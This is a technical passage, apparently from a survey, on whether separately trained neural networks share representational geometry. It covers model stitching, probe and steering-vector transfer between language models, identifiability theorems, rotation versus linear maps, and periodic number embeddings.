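This trick is harder in next-token prediction, because a language model chooses among tens of thousands of tokens and its choice depends on the context. Almudévar and Ortega prove that two representations that are equally useful for a detailed task are also equally useful for any coarser version of it. When they tested image networks on 100 classes and then on 20 groups of those classes, the similarity scores were higher for the groups, with rare exceptions. A successful stitch between language models is therefore better evidence than one between digit classifiers,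 as long as the performance measure covers the full range of predictions.

### Stricter versions of the test

Balogh and Jelasity recommend direct matching, which trains the map to reproduce B's own activations by minimising the average distance between M·h\_A + b and h\_B on the same inputs. One can then measure the remaining distance, or run the rest of B and measure its accuracy. With direct matching, every layer was most similar to itself. Between separately trained convolutional networks, matching layers by the remaining distance gave the layer at the same depth 92.5 per cent of the time, against 35 per cent for task-trained maps. Whenever direct matching gave high accuracy, the stitched activations also resembled the receiver's own, according to the detectors.

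The method worked less well on vision transformers, where the remaining distance identified the corresponding layer only 25 per cent of the time. Even CKA was right only 35 per cent of the time. Direct matching did better in tests modelled on those of Ding and colleagues, which check whether a measure tracks differences in a probe's accuracy. Across three image datasets and both architectures, the accuracy-based version of direct matching had rank correlations between 0.86 and 0.98. Those for Procrustes ranged from 0.99 to no significant correlation, a worse result than Ding and colleagues got with BERT.

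Direct matching can still miss differences that the chosen inputs do not reveal. Suppose model A gives the same activation to "May" as a month and "May" as a surname, and model B separates them. A map fitted only on sentences about months would not expose this difference. In *Grounding Functional Similarity by Invariance-Aware Model Stitching*, Athanasiadis, Karmush and Felsberg (2026) look for such cases. For each training image, they start from random noise and adjust it until the sender represents it almost exactly like the original image. They then train the stitch on these artificial images, with the receiver's own response to them as the target, and test it on ordinary images.

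If both networks ignore the same differences, the artificial images are as good for training the stitch as the originals. If the receiver responds to something the sender ignores, a stitch trained on the artificial images learns the wrong correspondence and fails on ordinary images. Athanasiadis and colleagues tested this with a sender that had learned to classify CIFAR-10 images by a coloured pixel added to each one. Under standard stitching, the sender agreed closely with an ordinary receiver in the deep layers, even with direct matching. When the stitch was trained on the artificial images, agreement fell to chance. Networks trained from different random seeds kept much more of their agreement.

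The method also largely stopped the stitch from exploiting clues that neither network had learned to use. It needs training targets from the receiver, so task labels alone are not enough. Athanasiadis and colleagues tested only image classifiers. Applying the method to a language model would require constructing different texts that produce nearly the same activation, which is harder because text is made of separate tokens and can't be adjusted gradually.

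A good stitch from A to B shows that A's activations contain what B needs for the task, but they may contain much more. Almudévar and Ortega therefore also require a good stitch from B to A, and take the lower of the two scores. Across 12,459 pairs of layers from 58 image networks, the two directions often gave similar results but differed widely for many pairs. Their rule would remove most of the surprising matches that Hernandez and colleagues found, because late layers fitted into early positions but early layers did not fit into late ones.

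Successful stitching in both directions still doesn't show that two networks' activations have the same shape. Almudévar and Ortega also measured how well a map could reconstruct each layer's activations from the other's. Stitching almost always succeeded when reconstruction was nearly perfect, but it also succeeded in many cases where reconstruction was poor, because the networks needed to share only the information relevant to the task.

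### Carrying features between language models

In *Transferring Features Across Language Models With Model Stitching*, Chen, Merullo and colleagues (2025) stitched a smaller and a larger model from each of three families. They trained one map in each direction by direct matching, with a penalty that encouraged the two maps to undo each other. The table gives the models' average next-token prediction loss, where lower is better.

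| Models | Smaller alone | Larger alone | Smaller into larger | Larger into smaller |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 70M and 160M | 3.60 | 3.14 | 3.99 | 4.21 |
| GPT-2 small and medium | 3.07 | 2.77 | 3.08 | 3.35 |
| Gemma 2 2B and 9B | 2.52 | 2.36 | 3.28 | 2.73 |

All six stitched models predict text worse than either model alone, though Chen and colleagues describe them as close to the originals. When Gemma 9B continues from the 2B model's activations, its loss rises by 0.92, so the probability it gives to the correct token typically falls by a factor of 2.5. The best result is with GPT-2, where the medium model's later layers predict about as well from the small model's activations as the small model does itself. An affine map evidently preserves much, but not all, of what these models compute.

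They also transferred sparse autoencoders, which are small networks that approximate each activation as a sum of a few directions from a large dictionary. Interpretability researchers hope that each direction stands for one recognisable feature. A transferred autoencoder was clearly worse than one trained on the larger model, but it was a good starting point for training. For the Pythia pair, it reduced the computation needed to reach high accuracy by 30 to 50 per cent, after counting the computation used to fit the maps.

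Probes transferred better than steering vectors. Across eight classification datasets, a probe trained on Pythia 70M classified activations mapped down from the 160M model about as accurately as a probe trained directly on the larger model. Chen and colleagues used steering vectors to make the Gemma models answer in another language. The transferred vectors worked well for some languages and badly for others, and tended to work better for more common languages. Vectors for general formatting instructions transferred less well.

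In GPT-2, features tied to the structure of a sentence, such as the last comma in a list, transferred fairly consistently. Features tied to meaning tended to transfer either very well or badly. The identity of a month is a feature of meaning, so a low average penalty would not guarantee that the months transfer well. All these results come from models in the same family with the same tokeniser, which makes agreement easier than it would be between families.

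### Why reading and steering directions transfer differently

A probe and a steering vector are both directions in activation space, but an affine map carries them to another model by different rules. Suppose two maps connect the models:

h\_B ≈ M·h\_A + b and h\_A ≈ N·h\_B + c

A steering vector δ is a change in the activation. If h\_A becomes h\_A + δ, the mapped activation changes by M·δ, because the shift b cancels. The steering vector for B is therefore M·δ.

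A probe w turns an activation into a score, w·h\_A. To get the same score from B's activation, one first has to translate that activation back into A's space:

w·h\_A ≈ w·(N·h\_B + c) = (Nᵀw)·h\_B + w·c

The probe for B is therefore Nᵀw. The last term is the same for every input, so it does not affect which inputs score higher.

In the example of the circle and the ellipse, M multiplies the first coordinate by three and N divides it by three. The direction (1, 1) in A becomes (3, 1) in B if it is a steering vector, and (1/3, 1) if it is a probe. The original probe gives a month at (x, y) on the circle a score of x + y, and the new probe gives the same score to its counterpart at (3x, y) on the ellipse. Using (3, 1) as the probe would give 9x + y instead. The two directions are 53° apart in B, although both came from (1, 1) in A. If the models differed only by a rotation, Nᵀ would equal M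 and both rules would give the same direction.

Even within one model, the best direction for reading a concept may be a poor one for steering. Suppose January's activations average (0, 0) and February's average (1, 0), but sentence length adds an amount n to both coordinates. The first coordinate alone then doesn't reliably distinguish the months. Subtracting the second coordinate from the first removes n and separates the months perfectly, so the best probe is (1, −1). But the change that turns an average January into an average February is (1, 0), which is 45° from the probe.

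Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, tested a range of directions between these two kinds for truthfulness and sentiment in Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen3.5-9B and Gemma-3-12B. They compared steering directions at strengths that equally disturbed the model's predictions on unrelated text. The best probe was not the best steering direction in any of the six combinations of model and concept. For truthfulness, the best probe shifted the model's preference for true answers only 21 to 64 per cent as much as the difference between the averages did.

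This creates a problem for a template, which fixes where each month's average activation should lie. Projecting activations onto the template's plane measures them along the differences between those averages. In Gemma, a truthfulness probe based on the difference between the averages for true and false answers scored a random true answer above a random false one only 60 per cent of the time, compared with 97 per cent for the best probe. A template therefore has to control how widely each month's activations scatter around their average as well as where the averages lie.

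### What transfers between model families

Sadeghi and Becker then transferred directions between the three models, which come from different developers. They fitted the affine maps on 12,800 pieces of Wikipedia text without concept labels, so the maps, unlike the task-trained stitches between image classifiers, could not learn the concepts from labels. They tested two concepts on each of the six ordered pairs of models, for twelve comparisons.

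They measured a probe's performance by the probability that it scores a random example with the concept higher than a random example without it, where 0.5 is chance. If B's own probe reaches 0.96 and the transferred one reaches 0.89, the transferred probe keeps 0.39/0.46, or 85 per cent, of the performance above chance. In their twelve comparisons, the transferred probes kept 81 to 91 per cent. For steering, they transferred the difference between the averages, and this vector kept 44 to 93 per cent of the effect of the receiving model's own vector. The transferred vector kept a smaller share than the transferred probe in 11 of the 12 comparisons.

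This difference between probing and steering is suggestive but not firmly established. Sadeghi and Becker decided in advance to call a role strongly shared at 80 per cent or more and weakly shared below 50 per cent. By those criteria, nine of the twelve comparisons were inconclusive, mostly because steering fell in between. The comparisons also overlap because they all involve the same three models. The probe scores were close to their maximum, where a large loss in separation barely changes the percentage. On a scale that corrects for this, the probes kept 65 to 79 per cent and did better than steering in nine comparisons.

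The maps may account for some of the loss in steering. On new Wikipedia text, they explained 48 to 70 per cent of the variance in the receiving model's activations, but on the texts about truthfulness and sentiment they explained only 13 to 47 per cent. A better map might carry over more of the steering effect, so the loss isn't necessarily due to differences in how the models use the concepts.

In some pairs of models, probes carried over by the wrong rule lost most of their performance. When Sadeghi and Becker used the steering rule to carry probes into Gemma, the probes kept between −10 and 17 per cent of their above-chance performance. The fitted maps therefore do more than rotate the activations. This does not prove that one model's activations are stretched relative to the other's, since a rotation fitted to the same texts carried most of the probes about as well as the correct affine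 rule.

A transferred steering vector can also work without pointing in the same direction as the receiving model's own vector. In ten of the twelve comparisons, the two vectors were between 36° and 58° apart. In the other two, both for sentiment in Gemma, they were roughly perpendicular or pointed slightly away from each other, with cosines of −0.02 and −0.17, but the transferred vectors still had 70 and 72 per cent of the effect. Sadeghi and Becker therefore describe their measure as functional rather than geometric.

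### The level of agreement that stitching supports

An affine stitch can show at most level 3 agreement, meaning that two shapes match up to an invertible linear map. Showing this requires matching the activations directly in both directions, with almost no error on new inputs. The language model results fall short of this standard, since stitched models within a family predict worse than either original, and maps between families leave at least 30 per cent of the variance unexplained even on ordinary text. These results support a partial linear relation, strong enough for many probes to transfer between models but not to determine where a particular set of activations lies.

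Even a very low penalty would not show that information about the months survives the stitch. Suppose one token in a thousand depends on knowing the month, and a stitch loses this information completely. If the receiver then has to guess among twelve equally likely months, its loss on those tokens rises by log 12, or about 2.5. The average loss rises by only 0.0025, far less than the penalties in the table.

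A more direct test would fit the map on text without any month names, use it to carry model A's twelve monthly averages into B, and measure how far each lands from B's average for the same month. Small errors would show that one linear map relates the months along with the rest of the text. A linear map can stretch a circle into an ellipse, so this result would justify a template that permits stretching but not a fixed circle. A designer could also carry a month probe over from A without retraining B or changing its geometry, though each pair of models would need a new map.

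## Does a rotation carry one model's geometry onto another's, or is a more flexible map needed?

A template with fixed lengths and angles fits two models only if their representations of the months differ by a rotation and perhaps a change in overall size. Most stitching studies use affine maps, which can also turn a circle into an ellipse, so their results don't show whether a rotation would be enough. Theory can show which maps training allows between two models, and recent experiments compare a rotation with a general linear map on the same models.

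### What equal predictions determine

A language model computes its predictions from the last activation, which it compares with one output vector per token. Write f(x) for the last activation after the text x, and g(y) for the output vector of token y. The probability of y is

p(y | x) = exp(f(x)·g(y)) / Σ exp(f(x)·g(y′)), summed over all tokens y′

Roeder, Metz and Kingma (2020) prove in *On Linear Identifiability of Learned Representations* that if two such models give identical probabilities, an invertible linear map relates their last activations.

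1. Take two tokens, a and b, and divide their probabilities, which cancels the sum. Both models give the same ratio, so taking logarithms yields (g₁(a) − g₁(b))·f₁(x) = (g₂(a) − g₂(b))·f₂(x).
2. Do this for D pairs of tokens, where D is the number of coordinates. Put the differences between output vectors into the columns of two matrices, L₁ and L₂. Then L₁ᵀf₁(x) = L₂ᵀf₂(x).
3. If both matrices are invertible, f₁(x) = (L₁ᵀ)⁻¹L₂ᵀ·f₂(x). The matrix does not depend on x, so one linear map works for every text.

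The theorem assumes that the models agree exactly on every text and have the same number of coordinates. The output vectors must also vary in enough directions to make L₁ and L₂ invertible, which takes at least D + 1 tokens. GPT-2 small has 768 coordinates and about 50,000 tokens, so it easily meets that minimum. The theorem covers only the last activation, but a designer may want to place a template in a middle layer.

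Marconato, Lachapelle and colleagues (2024), in *All or None*, drop the requirement that the output vectors vary in enough directions. They show that, under suitable conditions, a linear property holds either in all models with the same predictions or in none. One such property is that the step from "easy" to "easiest" is parallel to the step from "lucky" to "luckiest". An invertible linear map keeps parallel lines parallel, but it need not preserve equal lengths or right angles, so this result does not extend to circles.

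Two models can give identical probabilities without a rotation relating their last-layer activations. Multiplying every last-layer activation by an invertible matrix A, and every output vector by (Aᵀ)⁻¹, leaves all the inner products, and so the probabilities, unchanged. But many language models apply RMSNorm just before the output. Once its learned scales are merged into the output vectors, every last-layer activation has the same length. If two models' activations satisfy f₁(x) = A·f₂(x) and all have that length, A must preserve the length of every activation, and if the activations are varied enough, only a rotation can do this. The last-layer activations of two RMSNorm models with equal width and identical predictions would therefore differ only by a rotation.

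Roeder and colleagues tested the linear relation on four sizes of GPT-2, using about 2,000 sentences. SVCCA similarity was much higher between the models' last layers than between earlier ones, as the theorem suggests. But the four models differ in width and do not make identical predictions, and SVCCA ignores stretching, so the test gives no evidence about whether a rotation would be enough.

### Nearly equal predictions allow different shapes

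Separately trained models almost never make exactly the same predictions. Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues (2025) prove in *When Does Closeness in Distribution Imply Representational Similarity?* that the conclusion can fail completely when the predictions are only nearly equal. They measure the difference by KL divergence, which is zero for identical probabilities and closely related to the loss that language models minimise.

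Their construction starts with a model whose output vectors all have length ρ, and whose activation for each text is closest in direction to the correct token's vector. A second model uses the same vectors but reassigns them among the tokens. Both models predict the correct token, and their predictions differ only in how they divide the remaining probability among the wrong tokens. As ρ grows, the models become more confident, so this remaining probability shrinks towards zero, but their arrangements stay just as different. In a simulation, the KL divergence between the models fell from 0.89 at ρ = 3 to 0.0001 at ρ = 18, while the average canonical correlation never exceeded 0.001.

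By the same mechanism, a model could place the months around a circle in alphabetical order and still predict the right month whenever the text makes clear which one it is. When the text fits several months, the model has to give each a sensible probability, which limits how it can arrange them.

Nielsen and colleagues also found rearranged clusters in real networks. They repeatedly trained a CIFAR-10 image classifier with only two coordinates in its last layer. Trucks and cars were always neighbours, but trucks lay between cars and ships in one run and between cars and horses in another. The average canonical correlation between these two runs' representations was 0.55. Their test losses were almost equal, at 1.19 and 1.18, but their predictions were not, with a KL divergence of about 1.1. Two coordinates also leave unusually little room for arranging the classes, and in experiments on synthetic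 data, wider networks learned more similar representations.

A year later, Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues (2026), in *Logit Distance Bounds Representational Similarity*, identified a kind of closeness that does guarantee a nearly linear relation. It is the average squared difference between the models' logits, the scores that a model converts into probabilities. Unlike KL divergence, this distance gives unlikely tokens as much weight as likely ones. A small KL divergence also limits the squared logit distance, but only up to a factor of

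4·(log τ)² / τ

where τ is a lower limit on the probability that either model gives to any token. With 50,000 tokens, τ cannot exceed 1/50,000, so the factor is at least 23 million and the guarantee is useless in practice.

Nielsen and colleagues tested the difference by training student networks to copy a teacher that classifies pictures of birds. Students trained on KL divergence identified the species correctly 93 per cent of the time, slightly more often than the teacher. But a linear probe on their activations identified attributes such as crest colour only 6 per cent of the time, against 92 per cent for the teacher and 3 per cent for guessing. For students trained on logits, the probe reached 72 to 75 per cent. They have not yet run this experiment on language models. They suggest that when separately trained networks have similar representations, the similarity may come partly from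 how training proceeds, not only from how well the networks predict.

### Objectives that leave only a rotation

Other training objectives constrain lengths and angles directly. A joint-embedding predictive architecture (JEPA) learns to give similar vectors to two views of the same thing, such as two captions for one photograph. A second term in its objective keeps it from giving every input the same vector. *Proving and Improving the Platonic Representation Hypothesis with JEPAs* (Balestriero and LeCun, 2026) analyses a class of objectives that includes spectral contrastive learning. In its main case, the vectors must be centred and whitened, a constraint that allows rotating them but not stretching them.

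JEPAs trained separately on different kinds of data, such as images and text, provably learn the same arrangement up to a rotation if the training pairs relate the same states of the world in both kinds of data and the best solution is unique up to rotation.

The months illustrate the second requirement. Suppose a JEPA has two coordinates, and its training pairs join a month with itself half the time and with each of its two neighbours a quarter of the time. The best solution takes its coordinates from the leading eigenvectors of the table of pairs. The eigenvalues are ½ + ½·cos(30°·j), where j is the number of cycles per year. Centring removes the constant pattern (j = 0). The next two patterns have one cycle and an eigenvalue of 0.93, and the two after that have two cycles and an eigenvalue of 0.75. Because of the gap between 0.93 and 0.75, the calendar circle is the only solution, up to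 rotation. With three coordinates, the third could be any mixture of the two-cycle patterns, so the solution would no longer be unique up to rotation.

In *Same-State Pairs Make One JEPA Proof of the Platonic Representation Hypothesis Vacuous*, Li (2026) objects that there is no such gap when both views show exactly the same state. In the example, every pair would then join a month with itself, and all the eigenvalues would be 1. No pair would link January to February, so a circle of months in alphabetical order would have the same perfect loss as one in calendar order. For 60 states and eight coordinates, Li calculates that the best solutions form a 436-dimensional set, while the rotations of any one solution form only a 28-dimensional set.

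This objection does not apply to the proof if the pairs also link different states, as they do when neighbouring months occur together. Even then, Li points out that the theorem does not cover Balestriero and LeCun's experiments, because a caption describes only part of an image. The experiments can still show that some training pairs produce better agreement than others, but the theorem does not explain why.

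Neither paper extends this guarantee to language models. Balestriero and LeCun treat next-token prediction as a JEPA that pairs the start of a text with its continuation. In their account, these pairs are poor and there is no whitening to rule out stretching. Whether a rotation relates two language models therefore has to be measured.

### Comparing the directions that promote each word

Murphy and Brostow compare models through the directions that make each word more likely. They start from the Jacobian J, a matrix that describes how a small change in the activation at one layer changes the model's last activation, at the same position or later. They average it over many texts and positions. If u_t is the output vector of word t, the direction for that word is

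v_t = Jᵀu_t

A small change δ at the chosen layer shifts the last activation by about Jδ, which raises the word's score by about u_t·Jδ = v_t·δ. For a change of a given size, the increase is largest when δ points along v_t. The set of these directions shows how the model's later layers respond to its activations, which comparing activations alone does not show.

Murphy and Brostow computed these directions for 23 language models from five families (Pythia, Qwen3, OLMo-2, Llama-3 and Gemma-3), with 160 million to 32 billion parameters. They used 1,456 words that are single tokens in every family. For each model, they tabulated the cosines between all pairs of word directions. They then compared the tables using debiased CKA, which corrects for the chance agreement caused by width. They compared layers at the same relative depth rather than searching for the best-matching layers, which could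 have inflated the score.

Across 207 pairs of models from different families, agreement rose from 0.50 in the first block to 0.78 in late layers. It also rose with model size, mostly below one billion parameters. The table shows how much of the late-layer agreement remained under various controls.

| Comparison | Debiased CKA |
|---|---|
| Word directions in the trained models | 0.78 |
| Output vectors alone | 0.64 |
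| Trained output vectors, all layers reset to random weights (ten models) | 0.57 |
| Word directions, minus what the output vectors explain | 0.54 |
| Word directions, minus what word co-occurrence and simple word embeddings explain | 0.72 |
| Words shuffled in one model | 0.002 |

Much of the agreement between the models already exists in their output vectors. The residual stream carries these back through the network largely intact, even when the layers in between are untrained, so the fair baseline is about 0.6 rather than zero. The trained layers add some agreement of their own, since their agreement is 0.54 on the part that the output vectors don't explain. Ordinary activations agreed about as well as the word directions, scoring 0.76, or 0.88 after clipping extreme values.

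### What the 92 per cent measures

Murphy and Brostow tested directly for a rotation between models. For each of 56 ordered pairs of models from different families, they fitted a rotation from the first model to the second on 6,000 words. They then used it to map the directions of 300 other words, none of which shared a stem with the 6,000. They added each mapped direction to the second model's activations and compared the effect with that of the second model's own direction for the same word.

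Murphy and Brostow compared the side effects of the transferred direction with those of the receiving model's own direction. Pushing a model towards "dog", for example, should also raise the probability of "puppy", and should raise it more than that of "carburetor". They recorded how the probabilities of 2,499 other words changed under each direction, and calculated the rank correlation between the two sets of changes.

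| Map between the models | Middle layers | Late layers |
|---|---|---|
| Rotation | 0.78 | 0.72 |
| Rotation with each model's axes rescaled | 0.84 | 0.77 |
| Best linear map | 0.85 | 0.78 |
| Rotation fitted to shuffled words | 0 or below | 0 or below |

The rotation's correlation is 92 per cent of the linear map's at both depths. This ratio does not measure how much geometry the models share or how strongly the rotation steers. In late layers, the rotation and the linear map each raised the log-probability of the intended word by 17.6, about as much as the receiver's own direction did.

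The figure also depends on how good the "best linear map" is. Between two models with 4,096 coordinates, each output coordinate of a linear map has 4,096 coefficients, and 6,000 words are not many for estimating them. Murphy and Brostow therefore used ridge regression, which penalises large coefficients. They show that as the penalty grows, the map approaches a multiple of the matrix from which they calculate the rotation. With many more words, the linear map might improve and the rotation's share might fall.

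Both steering directions also act inside the same receiving model, so the test doesn't show that the two models respond alike. When two models from different families each used their own direction for a word, their side effects correlated at only 0.44 to 0.51. When each used its average activation for the word instead, the correlation was 0.62 to 0.68.

The map in the middle row of the table divides out the first model's variance along each of its main axes, rotates, and then applies the second model's variances. It performs almost as well as the linear map. Murphy and Brostow conclude that the linear map outperforms the rotation because it rescales axes, not because it shears them. A designer would still need to know how unequal the rescaling is in the plane of the months, which an average over thousands of words does not show.

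Murphy and Brostow also tested whether a rotation fitted to single words would transfer more complex behaviour. They extracted steering vectors for seven character traits from four instruction-tuned models and transferred them between the models with a rotation fitted to activations for 6,000 words. The transferred vectors shifted the traits in the right direction and had 57 per cent of the effect of the receiving model's own vectors.

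### Why might a rotation come so close?

Murphy and Brostow begin their explanation with normalisation, which commutes with rotations but not with stretching. Each model's angles are therefore a real property of that model rather than the result of an arbitrary choice of coordinates. This makes it meaningful to compare angles between models, but it doesn't explain why two separately trained models would have the same angles.

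The inner products between a set of directions determine its shape up to a rotation. For word directions, these inner products predict the side effects of steering, so a rotation carries one model's geometry onto another's to the extent that the two models respond to steering in the same way.

This still leaves the similar responses unexplained. Murphy and Brostow conjecture that the platonic representation hypothesis explains them, but leave testing this to future work.

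They tested the role of normalisation in image classifiers by replacing it with a function that acts on each coordinate separately. A rotation still achieved as large a share of the linear map's effect as with normalisation. But apart from overall scaling, the only linear maps this function permits swap coordinates or change their signs, and those are also rotations, so the experiment cannot separate normalisation from other causes. Their main results also rely on first-order approximations averaged over many contexts, on base models, and on single-token words.

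### Finding the rotation without matched examples

All of these maps were fitted to matched words or texts. If two models had exactly the same shape, one might be able to align them from their shapes alone, without knowing which points correspond. Balestriero and LeCun recount that researchers have done this with word embeddings for different languages, finding a rotation without any translated pairs.

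They also prove that the means and covariances of unmatched, whitened data contain no information about the right rotation, because every rotation of a whitened set of points is also whitened. Only finer structure can reveal the rotation. In a test with 100 classes of images, the rotation they found without pairs put the right class among the top five 64 per cent of the time, compared with at most 56 per cent in earlier results with language models. Guessing would give 5 per cent, so the shapes contain a good deal of information, but the method still fails on more than a third of the images.

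Symmetry can also make matching fail, especially when the template is perfectly regular. Twelve evenly spaced points on a circle look the same after any of 12 rotations or 12 reflections, so there are 24 equally good ways to match two unlabelled circles of months, and only one is right. Identifying it would require either irregularities in the circles or the positions of other words.

In *Harnessing the Universal Geometry of Embeddings*, Jha, Zhang and colleagues (2025) translate between text-embedding models without matched texts. Murphy and Brostow classify the map used for this translation as non-linear. Such a map can bend a shape as well as stretch it, so a successful translation does not imply that the two models share lengths and angles.

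### From thousands of words to twelve months

A rotation that approximately matches thousands of words may still match a particular small set, such as the months, poorly. Murphy and Brostow's results do not cover the months, because they selected only lower-case words and month names are usually capitalized.

Including the months would hardly have changed the result, because they are only twelve words. Suppose each of 6,000 words has a vector of length one, and the months lie on a circle of radius 0.3 around a common point. A second model is identical except that its months are scrambled around the circle, so that the circular parts of the two models' vectors no longer correlate. The scrambling reduces the sum of the dot products between matching vectors by 12 × 0.3² = 1.08, from a total of 6,000, so the Procrustes similarity is still at least 0.9998.

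The measured fit is far from this level. Murphy and Brostow report a Procrustes similarity of 0.77 between language models in late layers, against 0.40 for shuffled words. If all the vectors had the same length, 0.77 would be the average cosine between a word's two vectors after the best rotation, which corresponds to an angle of about 40°. That is larger than the 35° between January and July in the example.

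The effect of an error that size depends on how it is distributed across the twelve months, which the overall score does not measure. If every month is displaced by the same amount in the same direction, the circle has only moved, and a template with a free centre still fits. But if the errors differ from month to month, the circle may be unrecognisable.

Balestriero and LeCun's theory gives a reason to expect larger errors in fine structure. When two JEPAs learn from slightly different pairs, the limit on their misalignment is inversely proportional to the gap between the last eigenvalue they use and the next. This limits misalignment in directions with large gaps around them, but directions near the end of the spectrum need not align at all. If language models behave similarly, their representations could align on the months as a group but not on how the months are arranged within it.

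The months could also match when the vocabulary as a whole does not. Two models may have identical circles of months that are tilted differently relative to the other words, in which case no single rotation maps both the months and the other words from one model to the other. A template that does not fix the circle's orientation would still suit both models.

The test suggested for stitched models could distinguish these cases. It carries one model's monthly averages into the other with a map fitted on other text. One would run it once with a rotation and once with a linear map, each time subtracting any error shared by all twelve months. If the linear map puts the months in the right places and the rotation does not, the template has to allow for stretching or a different tilt. Comparing the 66 distances between pairs of months in each model would show which, because a tilt does not change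 those distances.

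## Do models agree on the particular shapes that templates are taken from?

A map fitted to thousands of words can fit well overall even when models differ greatly on a small family of words, such as the months, so studies of a particular shape are better evidence about it. Researchers have looked for three shapes in several models: the arrangement of numbers, the circles of months and weekdays, and the curve along which models count the characters in a line of text. All three recur, at least loosely. But models differ in some of the properties a template would hold fixed, and the best-studied model does not use its circle of months to add months.

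### Numbers in different model families

Llama 3 has a separate token for every whole number from 0 to 999, so the numbers' embeddings (their starting vectors) form 1,000 points. Their arrangement is partly periodic. For example, if a coordinate repeats every ten numbers, 3, 13 and 23 have the same value on it. A Fourier transform along the sequence of numbers measures the strength of each period.

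*Language Models Learn Universal Representations of Numbers* (Štefánik, Mickus et al., 2025) compared the number embeddings of eight models from the OLMo 2, Llama 3 and Phi 4 families. RSA between models was consistently higher for numbers than for 1,000 random tokens that all the vocabularies share, although some models, especially the Phi models, agreed less with the rest. The same 63 frequencies were strongest in all eight models. A thousand numbers have about 500 distinct frequencies, so two random sets of 63 would share only about eight.

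Štefánik and colleagues chose a list length of 63 because it was the longest that still gave perfect agreement, so the perfect score partly reflects that choice. With lists longer than about 250, the lists agreed better for random tokens than for numbers. The models clearly share their dominant frequencies, but this test does not measure how strong each frequency is. Two models could have identical lists even if the ten last digits lay on a circle in one and on a narrow ellipse in the other.

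The choice of layer seems not to matter much for numbers. Štefánik and colleagues fitted probes built from sine waves to six models reading ordinary sentences. The probes recovered the number with over 90 per cent accuracy in most layers. In a one-billion-parameter Llama model, a probe fitted to one layer also worked on most others, apart from the first and last.

### Shared periods without a shared arrangement

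The strongest periods are 2, 5 and 10. *Convergent Evolution* (Fu, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) reports them in transformers from GPT-2 to DeepSeek-V3, in other language models such as Mamba and xLSTM, and in the older word embeddings GloVe and FastText. Even a count of how often each number occurs in the training text has peaks at these periods, presumably because people write round numbers more often. That count is a single value per number, so it cannot form a circle. A peak at period 10 therefore does not prove that the last digits lie on a circle.

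Fu and colleagues tested the arrangement more directly by training a linear probe to read a number's last digit from its embedding. They trained models of about 300 million parameters on the same 10 billion tokens and scored the probes from 0 (guessing) to 100 (always right). The transformer's probe scored 85, which means it was right 86.5 per cent of the time. The probe for Gated DeltaNet, a modern recurrent network, scored 78. The probe for an LSTM, an older recurrent design, did no better than chance, although the LSTM's embeddings had a stronger period-10 pattern than the transformer's.

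They call the shared peaks "spectral convergence" and the readable remainders "geometric convergence". The second term is broader than what was measured, because the probe only tests whether the ten groups can be separated. Ten tight clusters in a scrambled order would also score 100 in a space with enough dimensions.

The transformer's other scores contain a hint about shape. The probe for the remainder after division by 5 scored only 63.5, although the last digit determines that remainder. The digits 3 and 8 leave the same remainder but lie opposite each other on a circle of last digits, so a linear probe cannot use that circle to group them. It needs a separate pattern that repeats every 5 numbers, and that pattern was evidently less clean in this model.

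### Why a strong period is not enough

Suppose we group the numbers from 0 to N − 1 by their remainder r after division by T. Fu and colleagues prove that the total power at period T and its harmonics (T/2, T/3 and so on) is

Φ\_T = N × the average squared distance of the group averages from the overall average

The power therefore measures how far apart the group averages are. If it is zero, the averages are all the same, and logistic regression, the type of probe used here, can do no better than guess. Fu and colleagues claim this for every linear probe, which is slightly too strong. If three even numbers were at −1, −1 and 2 on a line and three odd numbers were at 1, 1 and −2, both averages would be 0, but the rule "positive means odd" would classify four of the six correctly.

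Their theorem's more important half is that even very high power does not guarantee a readable remainder. The proof places every number on a line. Write n = r + mT, where m counts the complete blocks of T numbers before n, and set

e(n) = A·r + B·m

For T = 5, the number 13 has r = 3 and m = 2, so e(13) = 3A + 2B. We use the 25 numbers from 0 to 24 and set A = 1.

With B = 0.01, the numbers 3, 8, 13, 18 and 23 map to values from 3 to 3.04. The other groups are just as compact, so cuts at 0.5, 1.5, 2.5 and 3.5 separate all five groups perfectly.

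With B = 10, the same five numbers lie at 3, 13, 23, 33 and 43. The points are now in counting order, so the remainders along the line repeat 0, 1, 2, 3, 4. A linear classifier can only cut the line into five intervals and assign one label to each. Every complete run of five points contributes one correct answer, and each of the four cuts can add at most one more. The accuracy is therefore at most (5 + 4)/25, or 36 per cent, compared with 20 per cent for guessing. The same argument gives at most 10.9 per cent for the last digits of 1,000 numbers, compared with 10 per cent for guessing.

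The group averages are 0.02, 1.02, 2.02, 3.02 and 4.02 in the first case and 20, 21, 22, 23 and 24 in the second. Both sets are spaced 1 apart, so the power is 50 in both. The cases differ only in how widely the numbers scatter around their group's average.

In a real network, the direction of the scatter matters too. The variance of the LSTM's scatter was 8,569 times larger in its widest direction than in its narrowest, and this uneven scatter hid the periodic pattern. Along the direction that best separated the digits, the ratio of the spread between groups to the spread within them was about a hundred times smaller than in the transformer.

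Two models can therefore show the same pattern in the average position for each last digit, even if the digit can be read from only one of them. Fu and colleagues leave open whether this also happens with months and weekdays.

### What makes the digits readable

Fu and colleagues trained the same transformer on altered versions of the text to find out what the readable arrangement depends on. The peaks at periods 2, 5 and 10 appeared with every alteration, but the probe for the last digit did not always work.

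| Change to the training text | Score for the last digit |
|---|---|
| None | 85.4 |
| At most 8 numbers visible to one another | 77.2 |
| Context limited to 64 tokens | 72.0 |
| At most 2 numbers visible to one another | 53.0 |
| Context limited to 8 tokens | 51.7 |
| No number can see another | 45.0 |
| Context limited to 2 tokens | 40.6 |
| Numbers replaced by those from another text | 28.8 |
| Each number redrawn at random with the original frequencies | chance |

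The last row shows that number frequencies alone produce the peaks. To arrange numbers by their last digit, the model also has to learn which words and other numbers each number occurs with. Simple word embeddings use some of this information, and word2vec, trained on the same text, scored 29.3.

Architecture and optimiser also matter. Reducing the LSTM from 12 layers to 4 made no difference, but adding residual connections like a transformer's raised its score to 39 for the last digit and to 85 for telling odd from even. The transformer scored 85.4 with Muon, a recent optimiser, and 72.1 with AdamW, a common variant of Adam. But Mamba-2 did better with AdamW, scoring 80.1 against 76.7 with Muon.

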